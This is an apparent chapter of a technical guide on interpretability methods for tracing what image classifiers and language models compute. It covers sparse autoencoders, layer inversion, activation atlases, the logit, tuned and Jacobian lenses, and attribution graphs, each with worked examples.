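If features are directions, an engineer needs a way to find them. TCAV finds them from labelled pictures, but a direction it finds may represent something that merely accompanies the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how serious this problem is for 148 kinds of object in a late layer of the image classifier ResNet50. For each object, they trained a linear classifier on the activations from 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. These classifiers were right on 81% of new photographs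 on average.

They then collected photographs without the object that the classifier had wrongly accepted, and used only these as positive examples for another classifier, so the new "horse" classifier was never trained on a photograph labelled as containing a horse. These new classifiers still recognized the original objects with 74% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The original and new classifiers' directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which are found in similar places, had a similarity of only 0.44. So a direction can pass the usual accuracy test while largely representing the object's surroundings.

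### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without using labeled data. It can also find more directions than the layer has units, which older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives this second ability as a key reason for the popularity of sparse autoencoders.

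The autoencoder is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. It takes the activations x at one position of a layer and computes

f = relu(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i · d_i

The encoder's output f_i is the strength of feature i, and the decoder's d_i is that feature's direction. W, b, c and the directions are all learned. Training runs through many activations and minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i

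The squared distance penalizes reconstruction error. The sum, called an L1 penalty, discourages high total feature strength, and λ sets the balance between the two.

In the example with three arrows, an autoencoder with the directions fur, wheel and beak can rebuild the wheel vector (−0.5, 0.87) with a total strength of 1. With directions along the axes, it would need 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the true directions if the features are sparse.

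The sparsity penalty also makes features too weak. If a feature of true strength a appears alone, the autoencoder gives it the strength f that minimizes (a − f)² + λf. This is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9 and a strength of 0.08 becomes zero. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes this suppression of weak features and builds on a common alternative, the top-k autoencoder, which keeps the k strongest features for each input and sets the others to zero. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used top-k autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of a vision transformer, with an extra loss that trains features that have stopped activating to account for what the others miss.

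Activation maximization needs only a small change to visualize an autoencoder feature. The search maximizes f_i instead of a unit's activation, and backpropagation runs through the encoder and then the network.

### What autoencoders have found in image networks

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders with two to eight times as many features as inputs on five early layers of InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had found units in the layer mixed3b that each detect curves at a particular orientation, but they found none for some orientations. Gorton drew artificial curves at many orientations and measured the responses. Some features matched the known units, and others detected curves at the missing orientations.

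The autoencoder also separated some mixed units. Unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ rose, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the features depend on a setting the engineer chooses.

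Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't claim to have tested the method systematically. The choice of units to feed into the autoencoder also matters. InceptionV1's layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton at first used only one branch per layer in mixed3a and mixed3b. Autoencoders trained on all the branches together showed that many features are spread across them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also gives examples of superposition across layers, which an autoencoder for a single layer would miss.

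*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one set of 6,144 features for three vision transformers at once: DINOv2, which learned without labels; SigLIP, which learned to match images with text; and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. An encoder turns one network's activations into features, and three decoders try to reconstruct the activations of all three networks from those features. Feature 11 then refers to the same thing in each network, which usually isn't true of channel 11.

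Thasarathan and colleagues used MACO to make a picture of the same feature for each network. The pictures showed recognizable curves, crosses and keypads, and the simpler patterns appeared at a larger scale for DINOv2. For a feature that looked like brown grass in photographs, some of the pictures also contained birds, so the networks may not represent quite the same thing. Some features were active only for DINOv2, including several for lines that converge in the distance. An engineer comparing two networks could use this method to find what only one of them has learned.

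*SALVE* visualized features of ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier, and then tested whether the network uses them. Activation maximization of one feature produced images of round objects with the texture of a golf ball. Suppressing a "church" feature in the final weights reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. A "tower" feature was active for both churches and old petrol pumps, but suppressing it reduced accuracy mainly on the pumps, which suggests that the network recognized some of them by their column shape. This setting was fairly easy because there were few classes and the layer was right before the output.

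Pictures of a feature and the photographs that activate it most still need interpreting. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) automates the interpretation by changing a feature inside a vision encoder and having a language model explain the effect. Because the explanation is based on an intervention, it is less likely than a description based on those photographs to include things that merely appear alongside the feature.

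### Are these the network's own variables?

The features an autoencoder learns depend on how many it has room for. In the example with three arrows, fur and a wheel together give the activations (0.5, 0.87), and the two features have a total strength of 2. If the autoencoder has a fourth direction and the combination is common enough, it can lower the penalty by learning a single "fur and wheel" feature with a strength of 1. Sharkey and colleagues describe related problems in large autoencoders. A cat feature may split into separate features for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. In another case, a feature for words beginning with "e" doesn't activate for "elephant", because "elephant" has its own feature.

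Researchers disagree about whether feature splitting is a problem, since a cat and a Siamese are both reasonable things to represent. A general feature that fails to activate on some of its examples is worse for debugging, because an engineer who finds a cat feature inactive on a photograph of a Siamese might look for a fault in the network when the fault is in the autoencoder.

Training also affects the features an autoencoder learns. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that how consistently a feature responds to one thing changes during training, and that the change depends on the network and the degree of sparsity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that autoencoders can behave alike without learning the same features. Thasarathan and colleagues found that only 23% to 38% of their shared features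 had a reasonably close match in an autoencoder trained on one network alone. Random directions had no matches, and the features most often active in all three networks at once were more likely to have one. So the features aren't a fixed list of variables, though they are far from arbitrary.

Autoencoders also leave part of the activation unexplained. When trained separately on the three networks, they captured about 80% of the variation in DINOv2's activations and 70% in the others'. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which researchers replaced activations inside the language model GPT-4 with reconstructions from 16 million features. Its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The errors are partly predictable from the activations, so they probably contain structure that the autoencoder has missed. Adding the error back as a separate term restores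 the network's behaviour, but a fault may then be in that term, where nobody can interpret it.

A better reconstruction doesn't guarantee readable features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of autoencoder on three vision networks and three sets of photographs. To score a feature, they divided each photograph into a grid of 16 patches and had a model caption each patch. A language model read the captions and activations for five photographs, guessed what the feature detects, and predicted its activations on ten others. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, so 1 would be perfect. The last column below shows their results averaged over the nine combinations of network and photograph set.

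| Autoencoder | Features active | Variation captured | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| Top-k | 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit (adds features one at a time) | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 |

The low scores may partly reflect the captions, which leave out much of what is in a patch. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the scores against people's predictions for two features and found a correlation of 0.62, with a wide margin of error. Half of the features in the L1 autoencoders were active, which is hardly sparse, so those results may not apply to better-tuned ones. The study's other measures of interpretability disagreed with this score and mostly with one another, so a developer can't choose an autoencoder by one score alone. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) suggests that images are harder than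 text in general. In one layer of a model that handles both, features scored 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text on a measure of how consistently each feature responds to one thing.

The most serious objection to sparse autoencoders comes from a comparison with random directions, like the one made in 2013. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. These did about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and on changing a model's behaviour through its features (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

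Defenders can point to *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), in which features helped classifiers cope with unfamiliar kinds of image and made it possible to steer image generators. But the last of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons shows that successfully changing a network's behaviour is weak evidence unless someone also tries random directions. Gorton's artificial curves are more convincing because each curve's orientation is known, and a random direction would be unlikely to respond to only one of the missing orientations, although Gorton didn't test this.

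A direction may also be too simple a unit to visualize. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling up a layer's activations can switch later units on or off, so the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. For example, a later unit that computes relu(h − 1) outputs 0 when a feature sets h to 0.5, and 1 when the feature sets h to 2. An engineer should therefore look at inputs that activate a feature weakly as well as strongly, as Gorton did by sampling photographs from ten levels of activation.

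In a convolutional network, it makes sense to visualize individual units first, because this requires no extra training and omits none of the layer's activations. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many interpretable units in modern networks. An autoencoder is worth training when the units that matter are polysemantic, or when the layer is a transformer's residual stream. Any intervention on a suspected feature should include interventions of the same strength along random directions as a control.

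## How can one input be followed through the layers?

Pictures of units and directions show what a layer can detect. To trace a misclassified photograph through the network, an engineer also needs to know what each layer detected in that photograph and what information it passed on. Inversion can show what information each layer kept, and other tools attach pictures to the activations to show what the layer detected.

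### Reconstructing a photograph from each layer

To invert a layer, Mahendran and Vedaldi start from random noise and search for the image

x* = argmin_x [‖Φ(x) − Φ(x_0)‖² / ‖Φ(x_0)‖² + λ · R(x)]

Here Φ(x_0) is the layer's activations for the original photograph x_0. R(x) penalizes unnatural images, as in activation maximization, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Dividing by ‖Φ(x_0)‖² puts the mismatch on a similar scale for every layer.

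Suppose a layer has a single unit that adds up two pixels, and the photograph is (3, 1). The layer keeps only the sum, 4, which (4, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 3) also give. A small penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels makes the search favour (2, 2). The reconstruction has the right total brightness because the layer kept it, but its lack of contrast comes from the penalty.

For 100 photographs, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each of the 20 steps in a close copy of AlexNet. The mismatch in the table is the remaining difference in activations, as a percentage of the average distance between two photographs' activations.

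| Layer | What reconstructions keep | What they lose | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | Essentially the whole photograph | Almost nothing | 10% |
| Third convolutional | A photographic likeness | Some sharpness | 14% |
| Fifth convolutional | A photographic likeness | More sharpness | 26% |
| First fully connected (4,096 numbers) | Similar parts | The exact parts and their arrangement | 19% |
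| Last (1,000 numbers) | Some recognizable parts | Most detail, position and size | 9% |

The last layer's reconstructions look least like the original but have the lowest mismatch, because the measure compares activations, not pixels. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the late layers for a photograph of a flamingo, they got several flamingos, or parts of them, in different places and sizes. The last layer's activations are nearly the same for these images as for the photograph, so a network would have trouble counting flamingos from this layer.

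Some of the blur in the late layers may come from the penalty, which is 100 times stronger there than in the first layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose its strength partly by eye, because they wanted images a person could interpret. With a much weaker penalty, the activations still matched closely, but the images barely resembled natural ones.

Inverting only some of a layer's channels can show which of them carry a particular kind of information. The early layers of this network have two separate groups of channels. Reconstructions from one group contained mostly coarse colour, and those from the other contained mostly fine differences in brightness, although nothing in the training directly encouraged this division.

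A faster approach is to train a second network, a decoder, to turn activations back into images. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) used this approach to recover colours and rough contours from the higher layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. But a decoder also learns what usually goes together in photographs. If "banana" is the most probable class, the decoder can produce something yellow whether or not the network kept the colour of this particular banana.

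### Putting pictures next to the activations

Unlike a reconstruction, the tools in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* show which features a layer used to represent a photograph. The paper demonstrates them on InceptionV1 with a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. The simplest tool, the semantic dictionary, lists the activations at one position from highest to lowest. Next to each activation, it shows the picture that activation maximization produced for that channel. The user sees pictures of a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur instead of channel numbers.

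The article uses pictures because words would lose distinctions. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in the ears' droopiness, length and surroundings. Other channels may detect things that have no name. The dictionary depends on how well its pictures show what each channel detects, and a polysemantic channel, which responds to several unrelated things, needs more than one picture.

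Many channels are active at each position. The dictionary shows them separately, while an activation grid combines them into one picture per position. For each position, the method makes an image whose activations have a high dot product with the activations at that position. In layer mixed4d, this produces 196 small images, arranged like the corresponding patches of the photograph.

Grids from successive layers are probably the closest thing an image network has to a trace. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the early grid for the puppy and kitten shows simple combinations of edges. A later one shows rich textures and three-dimensional structure, and in the last one the user can make out ears, snouts, heads and legs.

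The grid looks neat partly because of how it is made. *Activation Grids*, a notebook with code for making these grids, explains that images made independently often don't fit together. For example, some dog snouts may face left and others right. The improved version therefore lets positions with similar activations share part of their image. This makes their images more likely to look alike, though each position can still end up with any image. The grid also exaggerates the features at each position, whereas inversion matches their strength, so the grid can't show what information the layer has lost.

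The pictures also don't show how strong the activations are. The lists (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) point in the same direction and produce the same picture, so the picture for a patch of lawn that hardly activates the layer can look as vivid as the one for the puppy's face. To correct this, the article scales the area of each picture by the length of its list, which is 5 for the first list and 0.5 for the second. But even a strongly activated feature may have no effect on the label.

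### Attribution from one hidden layer to the next

To estimate the effect of one hidden unit on another, the article uses gradient times input, with the earlier unit's activation as the input:

c_ij = a_i · ∂a_j/∂a_i

Suppose a later unit computes relu(2·ear + fur − 3·stripes). If the activations for ear, fur and stripes are 2, 1 and 0, their contributions are 4, 1 and 0, which add up to the later unit's activation of 5. If the stripes activation is 1 instead, it contributes −3 and the later unit's activation drops to 2. These contributions are exact because the later unit is active, so its output is a weighted sum. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes attribution between adjacent layers as reliable for much the same reason. Between layers that are further apart, the contributions are approximations and can depend on the method used to calculate them.

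To score a whole channel, the user adds up its scores over all positions. In the photograph of the puppy and kitten, this shows that the floppy-ear detector in mixed4d raises the score for "Labrador retriever". The user can also compare two labels, such as "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", to see which channels raised the score for each. Pointing at a channel shows where in the photograph it was active. Clicking on it shows which channels in earlier layers contributed to it and which later ones it supported.

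This resembles how Zeller's programmer worked back from a wrong output to the value that caused it. Unlike that method, the scores miss any feature the network should have detected but didn't, because a unit with zero activation always has zero contribution. If the network mislabels the kitten because its whisker detector didn't activate, that detector won't appear among the causes.

Adding up a channel's scores across positions also hides information. A channel that contributes 3 at the puppy's head and −3 at the kitten's has a total of 0. Adding across channels instead gives a score for each position but doesn't show which detectors were responsible. Keeping every unit separate avoids both problems but leaves tens of thousands of scores. Even with one score per channel, the article estimates that going through all the channels with a slight effect would take hours.

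### Reducing a layer to a few groups

Many channels are active in the same places and could be treated as one. To find such groups, the article writes a layer's activations as a table A with a row for each position and a column for each channel. It then looks for two smaller tables, S and C, without negative numbers, whose product is close to A:

A ≈ S · C

Each row of C is a group of channels, and the matching column of S shows how strongly that group is active at each position. The method is called non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Suppose three channels respond to ear, snout and grass, and their activations at three positions are (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Two groups reproduce these activations exactly. The "dog head" group (2, 1, 0) has strengths 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions, and the "grass" group (0, 0, 1) has strengths 0, 0 and 3.

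The layer mixed4d has 196 positions and 528 channels, so describing its activations with six groups takes 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488. Activation maximization can then make a picture of each group, and attribution can estimate each group's effect on the label. The article reports that groups seem more independent and meaningful when negative numbers are not allowed, although allowing them would fit the activations better.

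The user's choice of what to factorize affects what the groups leave out. Factorizing the activations favours what the layer detected strongly, so a weakly active channel may disappear even if it changed the network's decision. To find the cause of an error, an engineer would do better to factorize the attributions, which the article suggests for explaining the network's present behaviour.

The groups are also limited to one photograph, so group 3 for the puppy and kitten is unrelated to group 3 for the next image. The Kempner Institute's *Into the Rabbit Hull* places NMF in the same family as sparse autoencoders, which also approximate a table of activations as a product of strengths and directions. An autoencoder learns its directions from many images, so the same feature can be followed from one photograph to another. The variant in *Into the Rabbit Hull* also requires each direction to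 be a weighted average of real activations, which makes the directions more stable.

### From one photograph to a million

Activation atlases apply the idea behind the grid to a whole collection of photographs. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes the procedure for InceptionV1:

1. Run a million training images through the network and record the activations at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
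2. Use a layout method to place these lists of activations on a plane, with similar ones close together.
3. Divide the plane into a grid and average the activations in each cell.
4. Make a picture of each average and display it in its cell.

The article refers to the last step as feature inversion, but the search doesn't match the average as closely as possible. Instead it maximizes

(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ · ‖v‖)^n

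where v is the average and h the activations of the new image. This equals the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v, so it rewards images whose activations point in the right direction. Suppose v is (1, 0). The dot product alone prefers h = (3, 4), which scores 3, to h = (2, 0), which scores 2, even though (3, 4) consists mostly of something else. With n = 1, (3, 4) scores only 1.8 and (2, 0) still scores 2.

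In the atlas for mixed4c, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet on different kinds of ground, then to bare ground, beaches and water. Each cell also has a label naming the class its activations contribute to most on average. These labels mean little in the early layers, where a texture could belong to many classes.

To study one class, the user can fade out the cells that contribute little to it. For "fireboat", the atlas of mixed4d then shows windows, cranes and water, which later layers combine. The windows contribute even more to "streetcar". Water in the background favours "fireboat", while buildings favour "streetcar". An engineer might therefore test the network on a fireboat in a dry dock surrounded by buildings. The article similarly used atlases to predict that adding a baseball could make the network mistake a grey whale for a great white shark.

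Atlases of different layers also suggest how the network combines features. In mixed4c, sand and water appear in separate places, and both contribute to the "sandbar" class. In mixed5b, a single cell shows them together. The network may have learned a feature for sand next to water. But a position in mixed5b also draws on a larger part of the photograph than one in mixed4c, so it is more likely to include both. Each cell also shows an average, so its picture could blend things that were separate in the original activations.

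An atlas is poorly suited to following a single photograph through the layers. Similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of different layers, so an engineer would have to locate the photograph's activations on each map separately. The atlas also doesn't show which units make up a pattern, or any patterns missing from the sampled images. Its appearance depends on the layout method and the cell size, and large cells can average away an important feature. According to the article, atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare, so they are of limited use for checking a repair.

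### Plotting images by their activations

The map underneath an atlas is a layout plot. Researchers also use such plots without pictures, colouring the points by class, as Rauber and colleagues did. The usual methods are t-SNE and UMAP. t-SNE turns the distances between activations into probabilities that two images are neighbours, then moves the points until their distances on the plane give similar probabilities. Pairs that are far apart have probabilities close to zero, so the exact distance between them has little effect on the layout.

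No method can preserve all the distances between a layer's activations when plotting them on a plane. At most three points in a plane can be equally far apart, so four images whose activations are all equally different can't be plotted accurately. If they are placed at the corners of a square, the diagonal pairs look 41% further apart than the others. A layer with 512 units can have 513 equally distant points, and putting those on a plane distorts the distances far more. Nearby points in a t-SNE plot are usually similar, but the gaps between clusters don't reliably show how different the clusters are.

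Within these limits, the plots can show much about how a layer separates the classes. In the last hidden layer's plot of the house-number digits, training raised the share of a point's nearest neighbours that belonged to its class from 20.94% to 67%. Rauber and colleagues measured 85.02% for a more accurate convolutional network. In the plot of small photographs of ten kinds of object, most errors fell where the classes overlapped.

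In one plot, each digit formed two clusters. Rauber and colleagues found that one cluster contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other contained light digits on dark backgrounds. They suspected that this difference made the task harder, so they converted the images to outlines and retrained the networks. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the fully connected network and by 0.65 for the convolutional one. This is stronger evidence than the clusters alone, because they tested a prediction based on the plot.

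Comparing t-SNE plots of different layers can be misleading. A small change in the activations can make t-SNE move a whole cluster, so an image may seem to move between layers when little has changed. Rauber and colleagues reduced this problem by starting every layer's layout from the same arrangement, then drew a trail for each image through the four hidden layers. For MNIST, few trails crossed from one cluster to another, which suggests that the later layers mostly tightened existing groups. The trail of a misclassified image could show roughly at which layer the image joined the wrong group.

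*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) finds clusters without using the projection. The method connects any two images whose activations are within a certain distance, then gradually increases that distance and records when clusters merge. Suppose four images have the activations 0, 1, 5 and 6 in a layer with one unit. At a distance of 1 they form two pairs, and at 4 the pairs merge. The larger the gap between these two distances, the better the layer separates the two groups. However, a few images that lie between two clusters can make them merge early, and the method doesn't show which features separate the clusters.

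Athreya and Rosen also describe work by Alsallakh and colleagues, who found that early layers separate broad groups of classes and later layers separate the individual classes. An engineer whose network confuses two dog breeds should therefore not expect the early layers to separate them.

### Following an image through a vision transformer

Vision transformers are harder to trace than InceptionV1 because their patches exchange information and each layer only adds to a running total, which makes successive layers look alike. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 comparison by Raghu and colleagues, which found that representations change much less from layer to layer in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. It also cites a 2025 study by Dorszewski and colleagues, who labelled the neurons of vision transformers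 and found a clear progression from colours and edges to object parts and categories. Both findings can hold because a layer can add a new feature without changing most of the total.

Inversion gives mixed results on these networks. *Readout Representation* (2025) reconstructs images from successive layers of DINOv2 and CLIP, using the structure of an untrained image generator in place of a penalty. The CLIP reconstructions were unstable and often came out as a single flat colour, regardless of layer. The layers probably still held the information and the search failed to recover it, since Allakhverdov and colleagues used a trained decoder to reconstruct photographs from the last layer of a smaller CLIP network.

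They trained such decoders on 115,000 photographs and used them mainly to compare SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP2. The two have the same architecture, but SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions and to predict hidden parts of images. Its reconstructions were closer to the originals at all four image sizes. One of the two networks used to measure similarity was itself a SigLIP2 model, but the other, a CLIP model, gave the same result. The extra training tasks probably explain the difference, although SigLIP2 was also trained on text in more languages.

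A decoder can also show the effect of changing the activations. Allakhverdov and colleagues found a single rotation that swapped red and blue in the reconstructed photograph when applied to the activations at every position. The layer therefore seems to store colour in the same way across the whole image. All of this work covers only the last layer, so these decoders can't yet show where in the network information disappears.

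The method in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) sends a signal backwards from the late layers to the input, with small trained corrections between the blocks of the network. For 185 photographs of pets and a standard vision transformer, the resulting images had a correlation of 0.217 with the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.009 when the corrections were untrained. This is progress, but the images still resemble the originals much less than the photographic likenesses that Mahendran and Vedaldi got from a convolutional network.

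Sparse autoencoder features can replace channels in a semantic dictionary to show what a transformer has detected. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025) found features for both visual patterns and more abstract content in a CLIP network. If an engineer trains an autoencoder for every layer, as in the residual replacement model, the lists of active features trace the photograph through the layers.

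This assumes that each feature is a straight direction. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argues that many concepts form curved shapes with several dimensions, which sparse autoencoders can only approximate with straight lines. For example, the possible orientations of a curve in an image form a circle, which an autoencoder may divide among several features. If one of these features is active in layer 5 and another in layer 6, the trace appears to show that the network stopped detecting one thing and started detecting another, even though its estimate of the same curve's orientation may have shifted by only a few degrees.

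## How are the hidden layers of language models made readable?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Its hidden layers hold lists of numbers, as an image network's do, but activation maximization works poorly on them. The method searches for an image by changing each pixel a little at a time, and the result of each change is still an image. With text, no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog", so a small step along the gradient usually leads to something that isn't a token.

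The search has to swap whole tokens instead, and it can't try every combination, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. Researchers can use the gradient to find promising swaps, but the resulting strings are often gibberish, like the noise an unconstrained search produces for images. Text has no obvious equivalent of the blurring or slight shifting that helps suppress this noise in images. Researchers can still look for real passages that activate a unit strongly. But to see what a layer represents for a particular text, they mostly turn its activations into words.

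### The logit lens

In a transformer, each token position has a residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. After the last layer, the model rescales this list of numbers to a standard size (norm) and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

p = softmax(norm(h_L) · W_U)

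In 2020, a researcher writing under the name nostalgebraist applied the same step to earlier layers:

LogitLens(h_l) = softmax(norm(h_l) · W_U)

The result is a ranked list of words for every layer. This works to the extent that the layers share a format, which is plausible because they all add to the same total. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that using the logit lens amounts to replacing the remaining layers' contributions with zero.

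Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, a score for "nine" and a score for "seven", and ignore the rescaling. If the stream is (3, 1) after layer 10, the lens gives "nine" a probability of 88%. If later layers add (0, 3), the stream becomes (3, 4) and "seven" leads with 73%. An engineer who compares the two readings can see that the leading word changed between those layers.

On GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, nostalgebraist found that the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. The lens gave worse results on other models. In one example from Belrose and colleagues, it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even with an extension meant to help. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had read.

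The lens can be biased even when its list of tokens is readable. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large sample of text and compared the lens's averages with the model's own. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. At 4 bits, the lens gives the tokens the model favours about a sixteenth of the probability the model gives them, on a geometric average. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large model from one family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

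### Correcting the early layers

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. The later layers may add something that isn't zero on average, so leaving it out shifts every prediction. The format of the residual stream also drifts, so the same numbers can mean different things at layer 5 and layer 30. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A_l and a constant list b_l for each layer:

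TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l · h_l + b_l)

In the example with two numbers, suppose later layers add (0, 2) to their input. A stream of (3, 2) will then end up as (3, 4), which means "seven", but the logit lens decodes (3, 2) as "nine". Setting b to (0, 2) fixes this. If layer 10 kept the two scores in the opposite order, A could swap them back.

Training adjusts A_l and b_l to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones, while the model stays fixed. The tuned lens's predictions were less biased and more accurate than the logit lens's in all the model families tested. A tuned lens trained on one model also worked with little loss on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

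The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can be poor at showing the steps on the way there. If an early layer contains clues to the answer, training pushes the lens to predict the answer from them straight away. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output and was less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting hidden computation.

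Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, doesn't learn to predict the output. It measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer l changes the stream at the last layer, at the same position and later ones, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

J_l = average of ∂h_final/∂h_l

JacobianLens(h_l) = softmax(norm(J_l · h_l) · W_U)

The formula uses an average because an activation's effect in a single prompt depends on what the model is using the information for. The average describes what the activation tends to make the model output. If J_l leaves its input unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

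In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The table shows the lens's readings partway through the word "crookedly".

| Layers | Prominent words |
|---|---|
| Early | arithmetic, math |
| Later | nine |
| Later still | seven |
| Last few | edly |

The last entry is the next piece of the word to copy. The others appear nowhere in the output, and they are close to what a programmer would want from a trace. For example, if a model answered 4 to this sum and the reading was "six" instead of "nine", that would suggest the model had doubled the 3 instead of squaring it.

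The Anthropic researchers also intervened on the model's computation. They had the model think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and replaced the lens's direction for that item with the direction for another. After one swap, the model answered "Rugby" instead of "Soccer". The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. Some success was to be expected, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the output. For a more informative comparison, the researchers split the model's full representation of each item into a part built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength.

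So the lens finds something the model uses to report on its internal state, but it leaves out most of what a layer holds. The lens directions active at the same time never captured more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The lens produced only noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic method covers only single-token concepts.

The Jacobian lens's performance may also depend on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the logit lens on two much smaller models. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of one and at 22 of 23 layers of the other. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace part of the noise to particular token positions that corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their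 tests it showed intermediate steps more reliably, though they describe the work as preliminary. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, predicts that the lens will be useful but limited in practice, mainly for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour.

### Tracing a fact through its intermediate step

A lens reads each layer separately, so it doesn't show whether "nine" led to "seven" or merely came before it. Attribution graphs address this by estimating how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The features come from a sparse autoencoder or a similar network, and the estimates come from gradients, like the attributions between the hidden layers of InceptionV1. After removing the weak connections, researchers group related features and name them by hand, which leaves a diagram small enough to read.

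In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and answers "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, but in the graph, features for Dallas help activate a group of features for Texas. This group and features for naming a capital together make the answer "Austin" more likely. A weaker route runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorized association alongside the two-step route.

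The graph remains a hypothesis until researchers test it by changing the model's features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues switched off the Texas features and inserted California features from a similar prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a list of words that includes "Texas", because it shows that the later layers used the inserted state to determine the capital.

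However, the method often fails, so an engineer trying to explain one strange answer has a fair chance of getting nothing usable from the graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come mostly from that quarter. Each graph also covers only one prompt, takes a lot of work to interpret, and misses whatever the features don't capture.

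### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A language model can also describe activations in words. Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, inserts an activation from one prompt into the model's processing of another. For example, the second prompt might list several well-known names with a short description of each and end in a placeholder. If the activation inserted at the placeholder represents a person, the model may continue with a description of that person. This method needs no training, and its output can be a sentence instead of a single token. But the model wasn't trained to interpret inserted activations, and the output can depend heavily on how the prompt is set up.

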